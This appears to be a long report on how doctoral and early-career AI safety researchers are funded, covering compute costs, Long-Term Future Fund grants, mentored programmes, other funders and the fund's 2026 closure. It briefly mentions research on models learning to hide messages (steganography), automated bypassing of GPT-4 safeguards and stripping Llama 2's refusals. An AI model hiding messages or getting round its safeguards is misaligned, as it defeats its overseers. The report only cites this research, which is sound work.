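A $2,000 grant would pay for most of this study, and $10,000 would pay for three or four like it. If she also had a company's model grade 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), she would use 100 million tokens, which would add $100 to her bill for every dollar the company charged per million tokens.

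Costs rise quickly with more demanding methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts and so has to generate many of them as it trains. If that made everything in the example take five times as long, the study would cost about $10,900 at the lower H100 price.

The fund gave Scott Viteri $10,000 for computing. He later put the cost of an earlier reinforcement-learning project at about $30,000, including tuning and ablations, in a 2025 Manifund application, *Attention guided RL for human like LMs*. He had found that smaller models learned too inefficiently, and that he needed A100s or H100s even with memory-saving methods. At the $3 an hour he was then paying for an H100, $30,000 would buy 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months on a single chip. He also warned that the smallest model able to learn this way might be too expensive for a research project.

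### What the laboratory already has

Students have a weak claim on a supervisor's grant if their safety research falls outside the project it funds, and a new professor may not have a grant yet. Students can usually use the department's computers without a separate budget, but there may be too few of them, or they may not be powerful enough.

In 2021 the Cambridge laboratory that David Krueger was joining had about two GPUs per student, spread over many small servers and workstations, according to the Long-Term Future Fund. A student there confirmed to Adam Gleave, who assessed the grant to Krueger's group, that the shortage limited which experiments people could attempt and wasted their time.

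Two H100s that were always free could finish the 800-hour study in 17 days, but they would need about seven months for Viteri's $30,000 project. When the laboratory's chips are spread across separate machines, it is also hard to give one student eight of them for a weekend before a conference deadline, even if most are idle.

The type of GPU also matters. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, the usual size, and ordinary training needs several times that. The University of Chicago computer science department's *AI Cluster* page, updated in May 2026, lists 158 GPUs, of which 144 have 48 gigabytes of memory and 14 are H100s with 80. Users must be doing research with a member of the computer science faculty. A student there could probably fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter model on one of the 48-gigabyte GPUs with memory-saving methods, but a student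 who needed several H100s would be competing with the rest of the department for them.

### The grants for research costs

Few of the fund's published grants were for research costs alone. Between January 2022 and April 2024, four were only for computing and at least six were only for equipment, from a $500 laptop to $4,099 for safety research equipment. None of the equipment grants' descriptions mentions a doctorate. The table shows eight grants that paid for research costs, visits or events, and whether public documents describe the recipient as a doctoral student.

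| Recipient | Grant | Decided | What it paid for | Described as a doctoral student? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zach Freitas-Groff | $11,440 | July 2021 | Research assistants | Yes |
| Josiah Lopez-Wild | $2,500 | May 2022 | A computer | Yes, in a later grant |
| Alan Chan | $12,321 | November 2022 | Four-month research visit | No |
| Robert Kirk | $10,000 | January 2023 | Human evaluations | No |
| David Lindner and Jeremy Scheurer | $4,300 | March 2023 | Joining a research programme | No |
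| Smitha Milli | $1,500 | April 2023 | Attending a symposium | No |
| Scott Viteri | $10,000 | November 2023 | A year of computing | Not directly, but he names an adviser |
| Felix Binder | $2,000 | November 2023 | Computing for one experiment | No |

A "no" means only that the published line doesn't mention a degree, so some of these people may well have been students. Viteri probably was one when the fund paid him, because his 2025 application names Clark Barrett as his adviser, the usual American word for a doctoral supervisor. Only the grant to Freitas-Groff is among the 34 doctoral grants counted earlier. If the other seven recipients were all students, including their grants would raise the total value of doctoral grants by only 3 per cent.

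Freitas-Groff wanted to hire freelancers to collect data on close American referendums, to estimate how long the effects of a ballot initiative last. He argued that the results could help people influence policy and could show that economists can make progress on questions about the long term. Asya Bergal, who assessed the application, was more interested in his career. Bergal and colleagues report that referees considered him one of the most promising economists in effective altruism. A student could collect this kind of data alone, but few doctoral students have the time. A comparable grant paid a research assistant $4,500 for 300 hours, or $15 an hour. At that rate, $11,440 would pay for about 760 hours, or roughly 19 weeks of full-time work.

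Kirk's $10,000 also went to paying people, because he needed human judgements to compare methods of aligning language models. At $15 an hour, it would pay for about 670 hours. If each person took three minutes to compare two answers and three people judged each pair, that would cover about 4,400 pairs, before any fee to the company recruiting the judges. Using another model as the judge is often cheaper, but it can't show whether people would agree with it. Bergal and colleagues don't mention any results from Kirk's grant.

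The fund published little about the results of the computing grants either. Binder's was for an experiment on whether language models might learn steganography, or hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, as a side effect of harmless training. He was later first author of a paper on whether models can learn about themselves by introspection, which Evans, a co-author, lists as a paper at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. That paper is on a different subject, so it can't be counted as a result of the grant. In the application, Viteri described a finished paper on training models so that their written reasoning is informative, but didn't say who paid for it. If the fund's $10,000 went towards the $30,000 project, it covered a third of the cost.

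The best-documented result came from an even smaller grant, to someone the fund didn't describe as a student. Joshua Clymer received $1,500 to rent A100s for his first technical safety project, which tested whether a model trained to follow instructions on easy tasks would also follow them on hard ones. The managers liked the project because it was cheap and manageable, and addressed an obvious difficulty in alignment. Zhang and colleagues report that Clymer and his co-authors published a paper and a benchmark, and found that the models did not reliably follow instructions on the hard tasks. At the $2 an hour that Viteri quoted for an A100 in 2025, $1,500 would buy 750 hours. The grant may not have covered all of Clymer's computing, though, because a paper by him and three others is on the list of work that the Center for AI Safety's cluster supported.

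### Visits and events

Chan's grant paid for four months with Krueger's group, where he studied how to test whether language models plan beyond their immediate reward. It came to about $3,080 a month. An anonymous recipient got $4,309 in total, about a third as much, for a four-month placement at a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Other income might explain the difference, since a visiting student may still have a stipend from home but have to pay rent in two cities.

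Lindner and Scheurer received $4,300 between them to take part in a programme on mechanistic interpretability at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Milli received $1,500 to attend a symposium at Oxford on the safety of artificial general intelligence. A department that pays for students to present papers at conferences has less reason to fund a programme that teaches methods nobody in the department uses, or a symposium where the student isn't presenting.

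Five hours of vetting at $100 an hour would have added a third to the cost of Milli's grant. In 2021 a policy specialist requested $1,571 to attend a two-week summer school, and Bergal took a quicker approach. The head of EA Funds had met him and formed a good impression, and Bergal relied on the applicant's judgement of whether the course was useful.

### Machines instead of money

The Center for AI Safety, an American charity, gives researchers free use of a computing cluster instead of money for computing. Its *Compute Cluster* page lists 256 A100 GPUs for research on machine learning safety, with staff to help users. Running all year, the GPUs would provide about 2.2 million GPU hours, worth about $3 million at the October 2026 price, which is more than half of what the Long-Term Future Fund paid out in the eleven months to March 2024. The Center's *AISN #45* (2024) reports that the cluster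 had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers by the end of that year, with 77 of the papers from 2024.

One of the supported papers is by Krueger and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, the Cambridge student who received the fund's largest top-up. The cluster therefore gave at least one member of the group access to machines that his top-up and his laboratory probably would not have provided.

Students can't sign up for the Center for AI Safety's compute cluster on their own. The user manual, *Getting Started*, which was still online in July 2026, tells newcomers to have their principal investigator, normally a professor, contact the administrators. The form in *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* is closed, and was meant mainly for professors because capacity was limited. By 2025 the center was accepting new outside users only if they had a grant for AI safety research from Schmidt Sciences,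 a philanthropic organisation.

Schmidt Sciences let applicants to its 2026 call request money for computing or time on its own machines. Grants in the smaller tier went up to $1 million, but Schmidt Sciences was most interested in the larger tier, of $1 million to $5 million or more. The call closed on 17 May and was open to individuals as well as institutions, according to *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, but a student who needs $2,000 for one experiment would be unlikely to write a proposal on that scale.

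Public and university programmes also offer computing time in similarly large amounts. *DOE Opens Free Supercomputer Access for AI Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) describes a programme offering teams up to 10,000 node hours on the American government's Perlmutter supercomputer. Each node has four A100s, so the maximum is 40,000 GPU hours, worth about $54,000 at the October price. The organisers promised full consideration to proposals received by the end of April 2026, and would review later ones until the computing time ran out. Harvard faculty could apply for up to 64 GPUs for 30 days, according to the university's *Kempner Institute announces 2026 Accelerator Awards request for proposals*. Assessors for the UK government's *Cloud access call* score projects partly on national benefit and on whether they are mature enough to use the machines, and a student's first experiment would probably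 do badly on both.

Free access to machines is much better value than cash for a large project backed by a professor. Cash suits a student who wants to test an idea within a month, because anyone with a bank card can rent a GPU. Requests as small as Binder's and Clymer's would now fall below the usual range of the fund's successor.

### Credits from companies

AI and cloud companies also give researchers credits, prepaid amounts that can be spent only on the company's own services. In Manifund's *Fund thebes model tinkering*, a grant applicant mentions $10,000 of credits from Prime Intellect, a cloud computing company. The Schmidt Sciences call offered credits with the developers of leading models. According to the grants website Granted, Anthropic's 2026 fellowship for people moving into AI safety included roughly $60,000 of computing per fellow over four months, six times Viteri's grant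 for a year. The fellowship also pays a weekly stipend, and a doctoral student would probably need leave to accept it.

Companies can give credits generously because credits cost them less than face value. But credits would not have paid Kirk's evaluators or Chan's rent. Credits for a hosted model usually let a student query the model but not see its internal workings, which rules out most interpretability research. The company may also retire the model before the student finishes the thesis, and then nobody can repeat the experiment.

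The greater worry is that company credits may influence which questions students study. The Center for AI Safety's cluster supported research on automated ways to bypass the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4, and a study that removed nearly all of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 with a few hundred dollars of further training. Companies sometimes welcome such findings and pay for them, but a student who will need more credits next year may choose a topic less likely to embarrass the company that provides them, even if it puts no pressure on her.

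Some programmes reduce this risk by pooling money from several funders. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs the Alignment Project, which had £27 million for research, including computing, and had announced its first 60 grantees. Its backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, alongside governments and charities. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. A researcher whose results annoyed one of those companies could still apply for the others' money.

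## Research periods before a PhD

Professors choosing doctoral students have to predict who will do good research. Course marks are a rough guide, but a paper is better evidence, as is a letter from an academic who has worked with the applicant for several months and can describe what they did when an experiment failed. In machine learning, many applicants to the best-known programmes already have a paper, so someone who studied another subject or decided late may struggle to compete straight after graduating. A research period also tests whether the applicant likes the work. It is much better to find out in three months that they don't than to leave a doctorate after two years.

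Universities have little reason to pay for this preparation. Scholarships and most assistantships go to enrolled students. Beginners also take up a lot of a supervisor's time and often leave for another university just as they become useful. Economics is a partial exception, because some large American departments hire graduates as full-time research assistants for a year or two before they apply for doctorates. AI safety had few such jobs. In early 2022, according to Caleb Parikh in Bergal and colleagues, junior researchers had very few chances to try alignment research, and some found a mentor by emailing strangers or meeting someone at a conference.

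### Months with a mentor

The Long-Term Future Fund was paying for such periods well before then. Its *April 2019* (2019) lists $10,000 for Orpheus Lummis to learn current AI techniques before a PhD in machine learning. In 2020 the fund gave $7,900 to Charlie Rogers-Smith, who was finishing a master's in statistics at Oxford. He wanted to spend a year doing research with the machine-learning professor Yarin Gal and two of Gal's students while he applied for PhDs. The managers thought Gal could judge the plan better than they could and that his group could pay for it, but not quickly. They awarded a small sum so Rogers-Smith would have time to settle the plan with Gal or find another position.

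A year later the fund gave Benedikt Hoeltgen $19,020 to work for ten months with the same two students in Gal's group. Hoeltgen had published several philosophy papers as an undergraduate. He moved to machine learning during a master's in computer science, after talking to 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. Adam Gleave expected the experience to help with doctoral applications, but he didn't explain why the group wasn't paying Hoeltgen. If the group could have paid him, the grant mostly saved Gal money.

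The timing of a research period affects how much it helps with PhD applications. Most American computer science departments close applications in December for the following autumn. Someone who starts a ten-month placement in October has only two months of work to show that December, and the grant has ended by the next one. A placement that starts in January gives the mentor most of a year to get to know the applicant before writing a reference. Once the fund stopped using fixed application rounds, it could pay for placements starting in either month.

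James Bernardi received $28,320 to work for eight months with Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford. The project was to build a working demonstration of an AI agent that acts cautiously when it doesn't understand its situation, based on a theoretical design Cohen had helped to develop. Evan Hubinger, who assessed the grant, suspected that the design's theoretical guarantees would break down in modern machine-learning systems. But he thought researchers with a good record should have a kind of tenure, with funders supporting even projects the funders found unconvincing. He left the choice of collaborator to Cohen, and noted that Bernardi was a solid machine-learning engineer. Hubinger didn't mention any plan for Bernardi to do a doctorate.

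Bernardi replaced David Reber, who had received $3,273 for the same project and then stopped working with Cohen. Hubinger had expected Reber to learn a lot and perhaps do more theoretical work with Cohen later. By the end of 2021 Reber was a doctoral student at Columbia and had received his $20,000 top-up. He may already have been enrolled when he received the first grant, so it isn't clear evidence that a small project can lead to a doctorate.

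### A course, and a head start

Two of the grants counted as preparation for a PhD didn't pay for a research placement. Jeffrey Ohl received $6,557 in July 2022 to take one Harvard economics course that autumn and become a stronger applicant to graduate school. Economics departments care a lot about advanced coursework, so a good mark in a hard course can help an applicant whose first degree didn't include one. But an autumn course ends at about the time applications close, so the mark may have come too late for that year's round.

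Conor McGlynn received $17,220 to learn about AI governance before starting a doctorate in science and technology policy at Harvard. He apparently already had his place, so the grant couldn't help him get in, but it could still influence his choice of thesis topic. Students who plan to choose a topic during their first year may end up with whatever the department already studies, and arriving with a question about AI makes that less likely. The fund didn't publish its reasons or the length of the grant.

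### Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree

A master's degree is another way to gain research experience and references, but it is usually expensive in the United States, where master's students, unlike most doctoral students in computer science, often pay tuition. A funder who supports a master's as a route to a doctorate is therefore paying for a year of teaching that a stronger applicant could skip.

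The $40,680 grant to Mukobi covered nine months of tuition at Stanford from September 2023. As an undergraduate there, he had taken six graduate-level courses, and he had done demanding alignment internships, including one with David Krueger's laboratory. He planned to do technical research that could support AI governance. Zhang and colleagues explain that the managers compared him with graduates of MATS, the mentored research programme, and also considered what would happen if the year went badly. The managers thought that a master's student would be under less strain than a PhD student, and Mukobi already knew Stanford. Even if his research failed, he would have a qualification useful for a doctorate or a policy job.

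The managers compared this student with a borderline MATS graduate who would otherwise have received the grant. They could choose the student without deciding that master's degrees were generally a good use of money.

Mukobi later reported that the grant had let him spend time on coursework and research instead of part-time jobs. He produced several publications that received favourable press coverage, and four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to accepted him. He finished in March instead of June, so he didn't need all the money. The unused amount wasn't published, but if tuition was spread evenly over Stanford's three quarters, finishing a quarter early would have saved about $13,560.

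The four offers are a good result, but they are better evidence of the managers' choice of candidate than of the money's effect. If Mukobi applied at the usual time, around December, the professors assessing him could see only about three months of work done on the grant. He had taken the courses, done the internships and founded the student group before then. A student with that record would probably have had some offers without the grant.

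The clearer benefit was the time the grant freed. If he would otherwise have worked 20 hours a week for the two quarters he needed, that was about 400 hours. A third of the money went unspent, so each hour cost about $68, less than the $100 Gleave was willing to pay. On those assumptions, the grant was a reasonable purchase even if it made no difference to his admission.

The fund paid very different amounts for other master's degrees. In August 2023, an anonymous student received $115,000 towards a computer science master's at an American university, where they planned to do technical AI safety research. Anamarija Kozina received $9,890 towards a year's expenses when she transferred to a master's in mathematics at the Technical University of Munich. The fund gave no reasons for either grant.

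Funding only the master's thesis is often better value. The student does several months of supervised research, and the supervisor can write a reference afterwards. Between February 2022 and October 2023, five people received just under $100,000 in total to write, finish or extend a master's thesis. Matthias Dellago received $25,907 for six months of work on a thesis and paper about interpretability. Cindy Wu received $5,004 to extend her thesis over four months, on the condition that she spent at least one of those months on unpaid projects.

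### Whether early money changes more

Gleave thought that money before a PhD could change a career more than money during one, especially if it got someone a position they would otherwise have missed. At his estimate of $100 for an hour of research, Hoeltgen's $19,020 grant had to produce about 190 hours of useful work to be worth the money. A four-year doctorate contains about 8,000 hours, so the grant covered its cost if it raised Hoeltgen's chance of doing a doctorate in AI safety by about 2.4 percentage points, even without counting any work done during the ten months.

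At $25 an hour, the bottom of Gleave's range, the same grant would have to raise the chance of a place by 9.5 percentage points. Strong applicants are likely to get a place anyway, as Gleave pointed out, so their chances can't rise by much. Weaker applicants have more room for improvement, but their research is worth less. The best candidates for a grant are therefore people whose ability is greater than their record shows, such as a philosopher who has recently moved into machine learning.

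A successful applicant also takes a place that someone else would have had. In a safety laboratory, that person would probably have worked on safety too, so the field gains only the difference between the two applicants. The gain is much larger in an ordinary department, where the other person would probably have studied something unrelated.

### Working alone, and other risks

Preparation without a mentor is riskier. Daniel Eth, a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, described the problems of long-term independent research in the fund's account of a grant to Tegan McCaslin, an AI forecasting researcher on her third grant. He thought the greatest danger was that the work would lose touch with the field's real concerns. Independent researchers also get little feedback on their projects or skills, and good work may go unread because no organisation circulates it. Eth thought McCaslin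 had avoided the first problem, and he recommended sharing unfinished work more widely to reduce the other two.

A beginner is more exposed to all of this than an established researcher like McCaslin, and won't get a supervisor's reference from six months of working alone. Yet most of the fund's spending on preparation was neither for doctorates nor tied to a mentor. The four grants explicitly meant as preparation for a PhD totaled $43,897, while one anonymous person received $110,000 in 2022 to spend a year learning about alignment in preparation for a job in the field.

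Asya Bergal's worry about undergraduates who pretended to be interested in the fund's aims also applies to master's tuition, since a computer science degree is just as useful to someone who then joins a bank. A placement with a safety researcher is less useful to someone who is pretending, and the mentor would probably notice. A stipend for private study is the easiest grant to misuse, because the recipient is paid in cash and nobody sees the work every week.

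Many people who receive this kind of support never start a doctorate, and the managers didn't necessarily mind. Before the fund gave Joseph Bloom $50,000 for independent research, Thomas Larsen, another manager, encouraged him to apply for jobs at AI safety organisations, where Larsen thought people were generally more productive. The grant was for the likely case that Bloom didn't get one of these competitive jobs. For the field, a job at a safety organisation may be a better outcome than a doctorate. The money is wasted only if the person leaves the field after a year without having learned much.

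Short trials limit that loss. In June 2023 Bart Bussmann received $9,057 to spend two months finding out whether he was suited to alignment research, choosing a direction and writing up his conclusions. Learning that he was not suited to it would still have been worth the money.

### Mentored programmes

MATS offered most of what a good placement does, and participants didn't need to know a professor to get in. It began by pairing beginners with established alignment researchers for eight weeks in a shared office in Berkeley. The Long-Term Future Fund gave it $316,000 in June 2022, when it had seven mentors, and a year later it had 15. Parikh reported that the programme usually had many more qualified applicants than places, and that the vast majority of participants described a good experience. The one disadvantage he saw was that participants had fewer natural routes into a permanent job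 than interns did.

Eight weeks is also a short time to produce a paper, so many participants returned to the fund for money to continue. Between May 2023 and April 2024, the fund made at least 16 grants, totaling $476,726, for research during or after MATS. Its publicly disclosed grants to doctoral students for years of study totaled $116,046 in the same period.

The table compares some of these grants with the fund's earlier placements and Mukobi's tuition. Anson Ho, a recent physics graduate, worked on how quickly AI might advance once it becomes very capable.

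| Recipient | Grant | Length | Cost per month | Where the guidance came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anson Ho | $4,800 | 3 months | $1,600 | A postdoctoral researcher at Stanford |
| Benedikt Hoeltgen | $19,020 | 10 months | $1,902 | Oxford research group |
| James Bernardi | $28,320 | 8 months | $3,540 | Oxford doctoral student |
| Gabriel Mukobi | $40,680 | 9 months | $4,520 | Stanford master's degree |
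| Abhay Sheshadri | $15,075 | 4 months | $3,769 | MATS extension |
| Aidan Ewart | $23,159 | 4 months | $5,790 | MATS extension |
| Arjun Panickssery | $34,100 | 4 months | $8,525 | MATS extension |
| Danielle Ensign | $60,000 | 6 months | $10,000 | MATS extension |

Seven grants for MATS extensions, excluding one for part-time work, had a median of about $7,600 a month, four times Hoeltgen's rate. Some of the money may have paid for computing or travel, and the managers based many stipends on what people could earn in industry. Pay at that level may have discouraged some people from starting a PhD. A student stipend of $40,000 a year is about $3,300 a month, so a participant who moved from a typical extension to a PhD could lose more than half their income.

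By 2025 a graduate interested in AI safety could choose from several such programmes, and MATS offered many participants a longer paid extension. The Centre for the Governance of AI ran paid fellowships of a few months for people interested in policy. LASR Labs in London put small teams to work on a paper under a supervisor. Anthropic also ran a fellowship. Because applicants competed for places, organisers could compare them more easily than a fund manager reading one application at a time. A good mentor could then write the reference a participant needed to apply for a doctorate.

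These programmes had taken over much of the fund's work for people like Hoeltgen, but they ran on fixed dates, often required a move to London or California, and mostly covered AI. An economist who needed one more course, or a biologist who wanted four months in a pandemic laboratory, still had to find a funder willing to consider an individual request. EA Funds' successor to the fund, the Transformative AI Fund, would seldom suit either of them.

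## Other small funders and the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund

Several other funders considered requests from individual students. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) ran the fund most similar to the Long-Term Future Fund in what it paid for. CLR is a research charity concerned with s-risks, meaning futures in which advanced technology, especially AI, causes suffering on a vast scale.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk's fund

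CLR's fund paid for tuition, teaching buyouts, travel and final years of study. People of any background could apply at any time, but they needed some prospect of doing good work on s-risks. A simple majority of the managers, usually three or four people, decided each case, according to Granted AI, a grants website that reproduces the fund's list of past grants. At least five of those grants went to doctoral students.

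| Recipient | Date | Grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony DiGiovanni, Michigan | August 2020 to September 2021 | $83,343 | Tuition and stipend in place of teaching |
| Caspar Oesterheld, Duke | From August 2021 | $100,000 | More research time and travel |
| Gary O'Brien | November 2022 | – | Teaching buyout in the final year |
| Julia Karbing | October 2024 | £10,355 | DPhil in engineering science |
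| Ali Ladak | December 2024 | £18,000 | Final year of a PhD on the moral psychology of animals and digital minds |

DiGiovanni's grant shows how much a teaching buyout can cost when the teaching job also covers tuition. He was in the second year of a statistics doctorate and would otherwise have taught an introductory class. He estimated that the first payment of $36,081 freed 15 hours a week for 15 weeks, or 225 hours, which comes to $160 an hour. Only $10,800 of the payment was his stipend, at $2,700 a month for four months, or $48 for each hour freed. The other $112 an hour went on tuition that the teaching job would presumably have covered. By Adam Gleave's prices at the Long-Term Future Fund, the grant would have been attractive at $48 an hour and doubtful at $160.

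The last of DiGiovanni's three payments was $11,181, little more than four months' stipend, so someone else was probably paying his tuition by then. The managers also thought that teaching the class would be much worse for his career, and his supervisor agreed. The managers were less worried about adverse selection because they already knew he had been accepted to CLR's summer research fellowship.

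Oesterheld's $100,000 was more than the Long-Term Future Fund's largest top-up. He was in the fourth year of a computer science doctorate and had a solid publication record. The managers expected the money to free some of his time and let him visit collaborators more often, which they thought especially useful because he was likely to move to a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. They published no estimate of how much time it would free.

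CLR also gave the University of Michigan $251,060 over two years for Professor Michael Wellman's research on how AI agents bargain, including the cost of one graduate student. The managers disagreed about the merit of this research but decided it was worth the risk. As with David Krueger's grant at Cambridge, the funder let the academic choose the student.

The fund also supported master's students, sometimes with several grants. It gave Sylvester Kollin £39,180 for a degree at the London School of Economics a year after paying for his independent research. Timothy Chan received $85,144 for a conversion course in computer science, after a smaller grant to spend four months in Beijing and before another for a research project. A fund with such a narrow purpose has few suitable applicants and can support the same people for years, but students the managers have never met may find it harder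 to get a grant.

From 2022, CLR's published grant entries shrink to a line or two, much as the Long-Term Future Fund's did. When Granted AI copied CLR's page, CLR was still taking applications but had not yet made any grants in 2025.

### Manifund's regrantors

Manifund is a website where people publicly seek funding for projects. It also gives budgets to regrantors, who make grants at their own discretion. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, their 331 grants came to $5.1 million, an average of about $15,400, but 72 of the 146 grants made between April 2025 and June 2026 were for about $5,000 or less.

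A regrantor can approve a grant alone. Ryan Kidd, a regrantor who helps run the MATS training programme, gave $900 in October 2025 so that a student could present interpretability research at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He made five other grants of between $500 and about $2,000 towards individual trips to conferences and workshops, and the six grants totalled about $5,500. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers would have funded the $2,000 conference trip on their list of fictional grants only with far more money than they had. Kidd may have thought better of his applicants' research, but he also didn't need to ask colleagues to read each application and vote.

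None of the 146 grant titles mentions a doctorate. Larger awards to individuals included $38,000 for "general career support" and $32,000 for a three-month move into AI safety. Regrantors who know a field well often look for projects themselves, which favours students they have already met. Neel Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship partly because he thought other funders had missed it, which meant he didn't need to worry about adverse selection. A student whose scholarship application had been rejected would have trouble arguing that other funders had missed them.

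The Long-Term Future Fund had earlier awarded money to at least three of the regrantors, Joel Becker, Marius Hobbhahn and Richard Ngo, for their doctorates or for work they did alongside their doctorates. These three know from experience what a small grant can do for a student, though there is no sign in the list that they used their budgets mainly for students.

A public application can also attract money from outside Manifund, or at least record that a student was looking for it. Aaron Maiwald posted a proposal for a doctorate on microbial forensics, which traces where a microbe came from. By June 2025 he had marked it as funded on the site's page for projects tagged Long-Term Future Fund, although nobody had given him money through Manifund. The disadvantage is that supervisors and future employers can read the request, including its budget.

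### The AI Risk Mitigation Fund

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) opened in December 2023 to work only on catastrophic risks from AI. A doctoral student working on AI safety could reasonably have asked it for the same kinds of support they could seek from the Long-Term Future Fund. However, ARM Fund's *Grants* page lists only awards that its team had recommended for the Long-Term Future Fund, with a note that details of its own grants will follow, so the page doesn't show whether ARM Fund itself has supported students.

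One of those awards gave Hobbhahn, then at a Max Planck research school in Germany, $30,103 for nine months of independent AI safety research alongside his PhD, or about $3,300 a month on top of any pay from the school. Another provided $55,000 of computing, more than five times what Scott Viteri received for a year's computing, to Akbir Khan at University College London, who was testing whether debates between AI systems can help people judge the systems' answers.

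The fund was still active in 2026, and some of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers planned to keep making grants through it part-time.

### Help through a research group, and the large neighbour

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an American charity, works mainly with university groups that study large-scale risks. Universities can be slow to approve an unusual purchase or hire someone for a short job. BERI buys and hires for these groups from its own budget, so it can supply a research assistant or a piece of equipment that the university would take months to provide. This helps students whose supervisors already work with BERI, but it does little for those who need money for rent or tuition, or whose department has no such group.

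Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is far larger than any of these funders. According to EA Funds, in 2026 it raised to $1 billion its funding for charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective giving in global health and poverty. That is nearly thirty times what the Long-Term Future Fund awarded in nine years. Coefficient Giving's career-development funding can support graduate study, independent study and changes of career for people who want to reduce global catastrophic risks, so it overlaps closely with the Long-Term Future Fund's grants to students. Coefficient Giving has also run a fellowship for doctoral students in AI.

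A large funder can make a small one in the same field less necessary, but it can also leave students dependent on one organisation's opinion of their subject. The Long-Term Future Fund only partly reduced this dependence, because so much of its money came from the same large funder.

### Why the managers stopped

On 11 August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund's managers announced that they were stepping back and closing the fund. It still had about $3.7 million, nearly four times its reserve in July 2023, though at that year's rate of spending this would have lasted less than four months.

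Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, explained its closure in the announcement and stressed that his colleagues might not share all his reasons. When the fund began in 2017, few others made grants in AI safety. By 2026 several funders had large programmes for technical research, policy and people changing careers, and employees of AI companies were expected to give away billions of dollars.

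Parikh thought that, to handle so much money well, the field had a more urgent need for people who could notice underrated ideas and act on them than for more hours to read applications. He thought full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop that ability, because full-time grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing technical work, and their past commitments make it hard to change direction. The Long-Term Future Fund had therefore relied on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work they were funding.

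Parikh acknowledged that this system had a drawback, because small grants in particular benefit from dedicated staff who can get through many applications and handle payments. Doctoral students needed help from both working researchers, who were better placed to judge a thesis proposal, and full-time administrators, who were more likely to answer before term started.

The managers also thought their other work would achieve more. Oliver Habryka had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform through which many donors can fund projects together.

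The remaining reason was legal and administrative. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that housed the fund, was comfortable with most of its grants. But many of the grants that excited Parikh most were difficult for CEA because they went to individuals or companies, or came close to political advocacy. They took a disproportionate amount of time and exposed CEA to legal or reputational risk, and he adjusted which grants he would consider to suit the charity. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable, but no longer wanted to work within it.

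Doctoral students were probably not the main difficulty, since tuition is an ordinary charitable expense. The argument that other funders had arrived is also weaker for students than for career changers. Programmes like MATS had multiplied, but none would pay an enrolled student's tuition after a supervisor lost a grant. Among the smaller funders, CLR considered only work related to s-risks, and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund had published no student grants of its own.

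Parikh didn't give the successor the old fund's name because he thought the old fund's record was mostly the result of particular people's judgement. Donors seem to have needed that distinction between the funds. Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to donate, explained in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it could not apply its evaluation of the old fund to the successor. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, another pooled fund, was also closing, so small donors lost two established ways of supporting the field in the same year.

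### Where the balance went

The managers set aside three quarters of the balance, about $2.8 million, for existing applicants and other projects within the fund's scope. The remaining quarter, about $0.9 million, went to start EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund. Habryka expected about $2 million of the larger share to go through the first round of Lightcone Commons, which would leave about $0.8 million for the managers to award by their usual method. Applicants who had agreed to share their applications didn't need to apply again, because the managers had already passed those applications to the new platform.

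The arrangement had an obvious conflict of interest, since Habryka was a manager of the fund and ran the platform that would receive its money. Lightcone waived its fees, which would have been about $100,000 on $2 million at the normal 5 per cent. One commenter on the announcement welcomed this but pointed out that the greater risk was bias in choosing recipients, many of whom would be friends or former colleagues of the people deciding. The same had been true of the Long-Term Future Fund throughout its life.

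### How Lightcone Commons divides the money

Lightcone Commons expected its funders to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, offered $10 million on condition that others gave as much. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds much of Coefficient Giving's work, was listed for about $5 million and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund for about $2 million. With the other donors, the provisional total was about $24 million, of which about 8 per cent was from the Long-Term Future Fund.

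The platform is open to individuals anywhere in principle, but Habryka warned that sending money to people in Russia or India was close to impossible. According to its *Apply for funding* page, Lightcone Commons offers fiscal sponsorship to individuals whose work qualifies as charitable. An application has four required parts, and the applicant can edit it after submission.

Evaluators read applications and rank them by priority. Under an evaluator's ranking, money should go to the best project until another dollar there would do no more good than a dollar to the next one, and so on down the list. A funder can rank projects in the same way, or rank which evaluators to trust. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to the total each is giving.

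For example, a student asks for $30,000. One funder, giving $4 million in the round, wants to cover all of it. Another, giving $1 million, thinks the project is worth only $10,000. They split the first $10,000 four to one, so the larger funder pays $8,000 and the smaller one $2,000. The larger funder then pays the other $20,000 alone. Neither funder gains by waiting for the other to pay first.

The method comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process. In one round, six evaluators stated how much good additional money would do for each applicant, and an algorithm allocated each evaluator's share of the money in turn (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Lightcone Commons dropped the requirements that every evaluator review every application and that projects normally receive a small early grant before competing on equal terms.

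For a student with an unusual topic, the biggest change from the Long-Term Future Fund is that nobody can block a grant. Under the old averaging method, one very low score could get an application rejected. On the new platform, one convinced evaluator with enough money to allocate can fund the student even if the others disagree. This helps research that divides experts, but it also removes a protection against harmful grants, a risk the managers took seriously when they averaged their votes.

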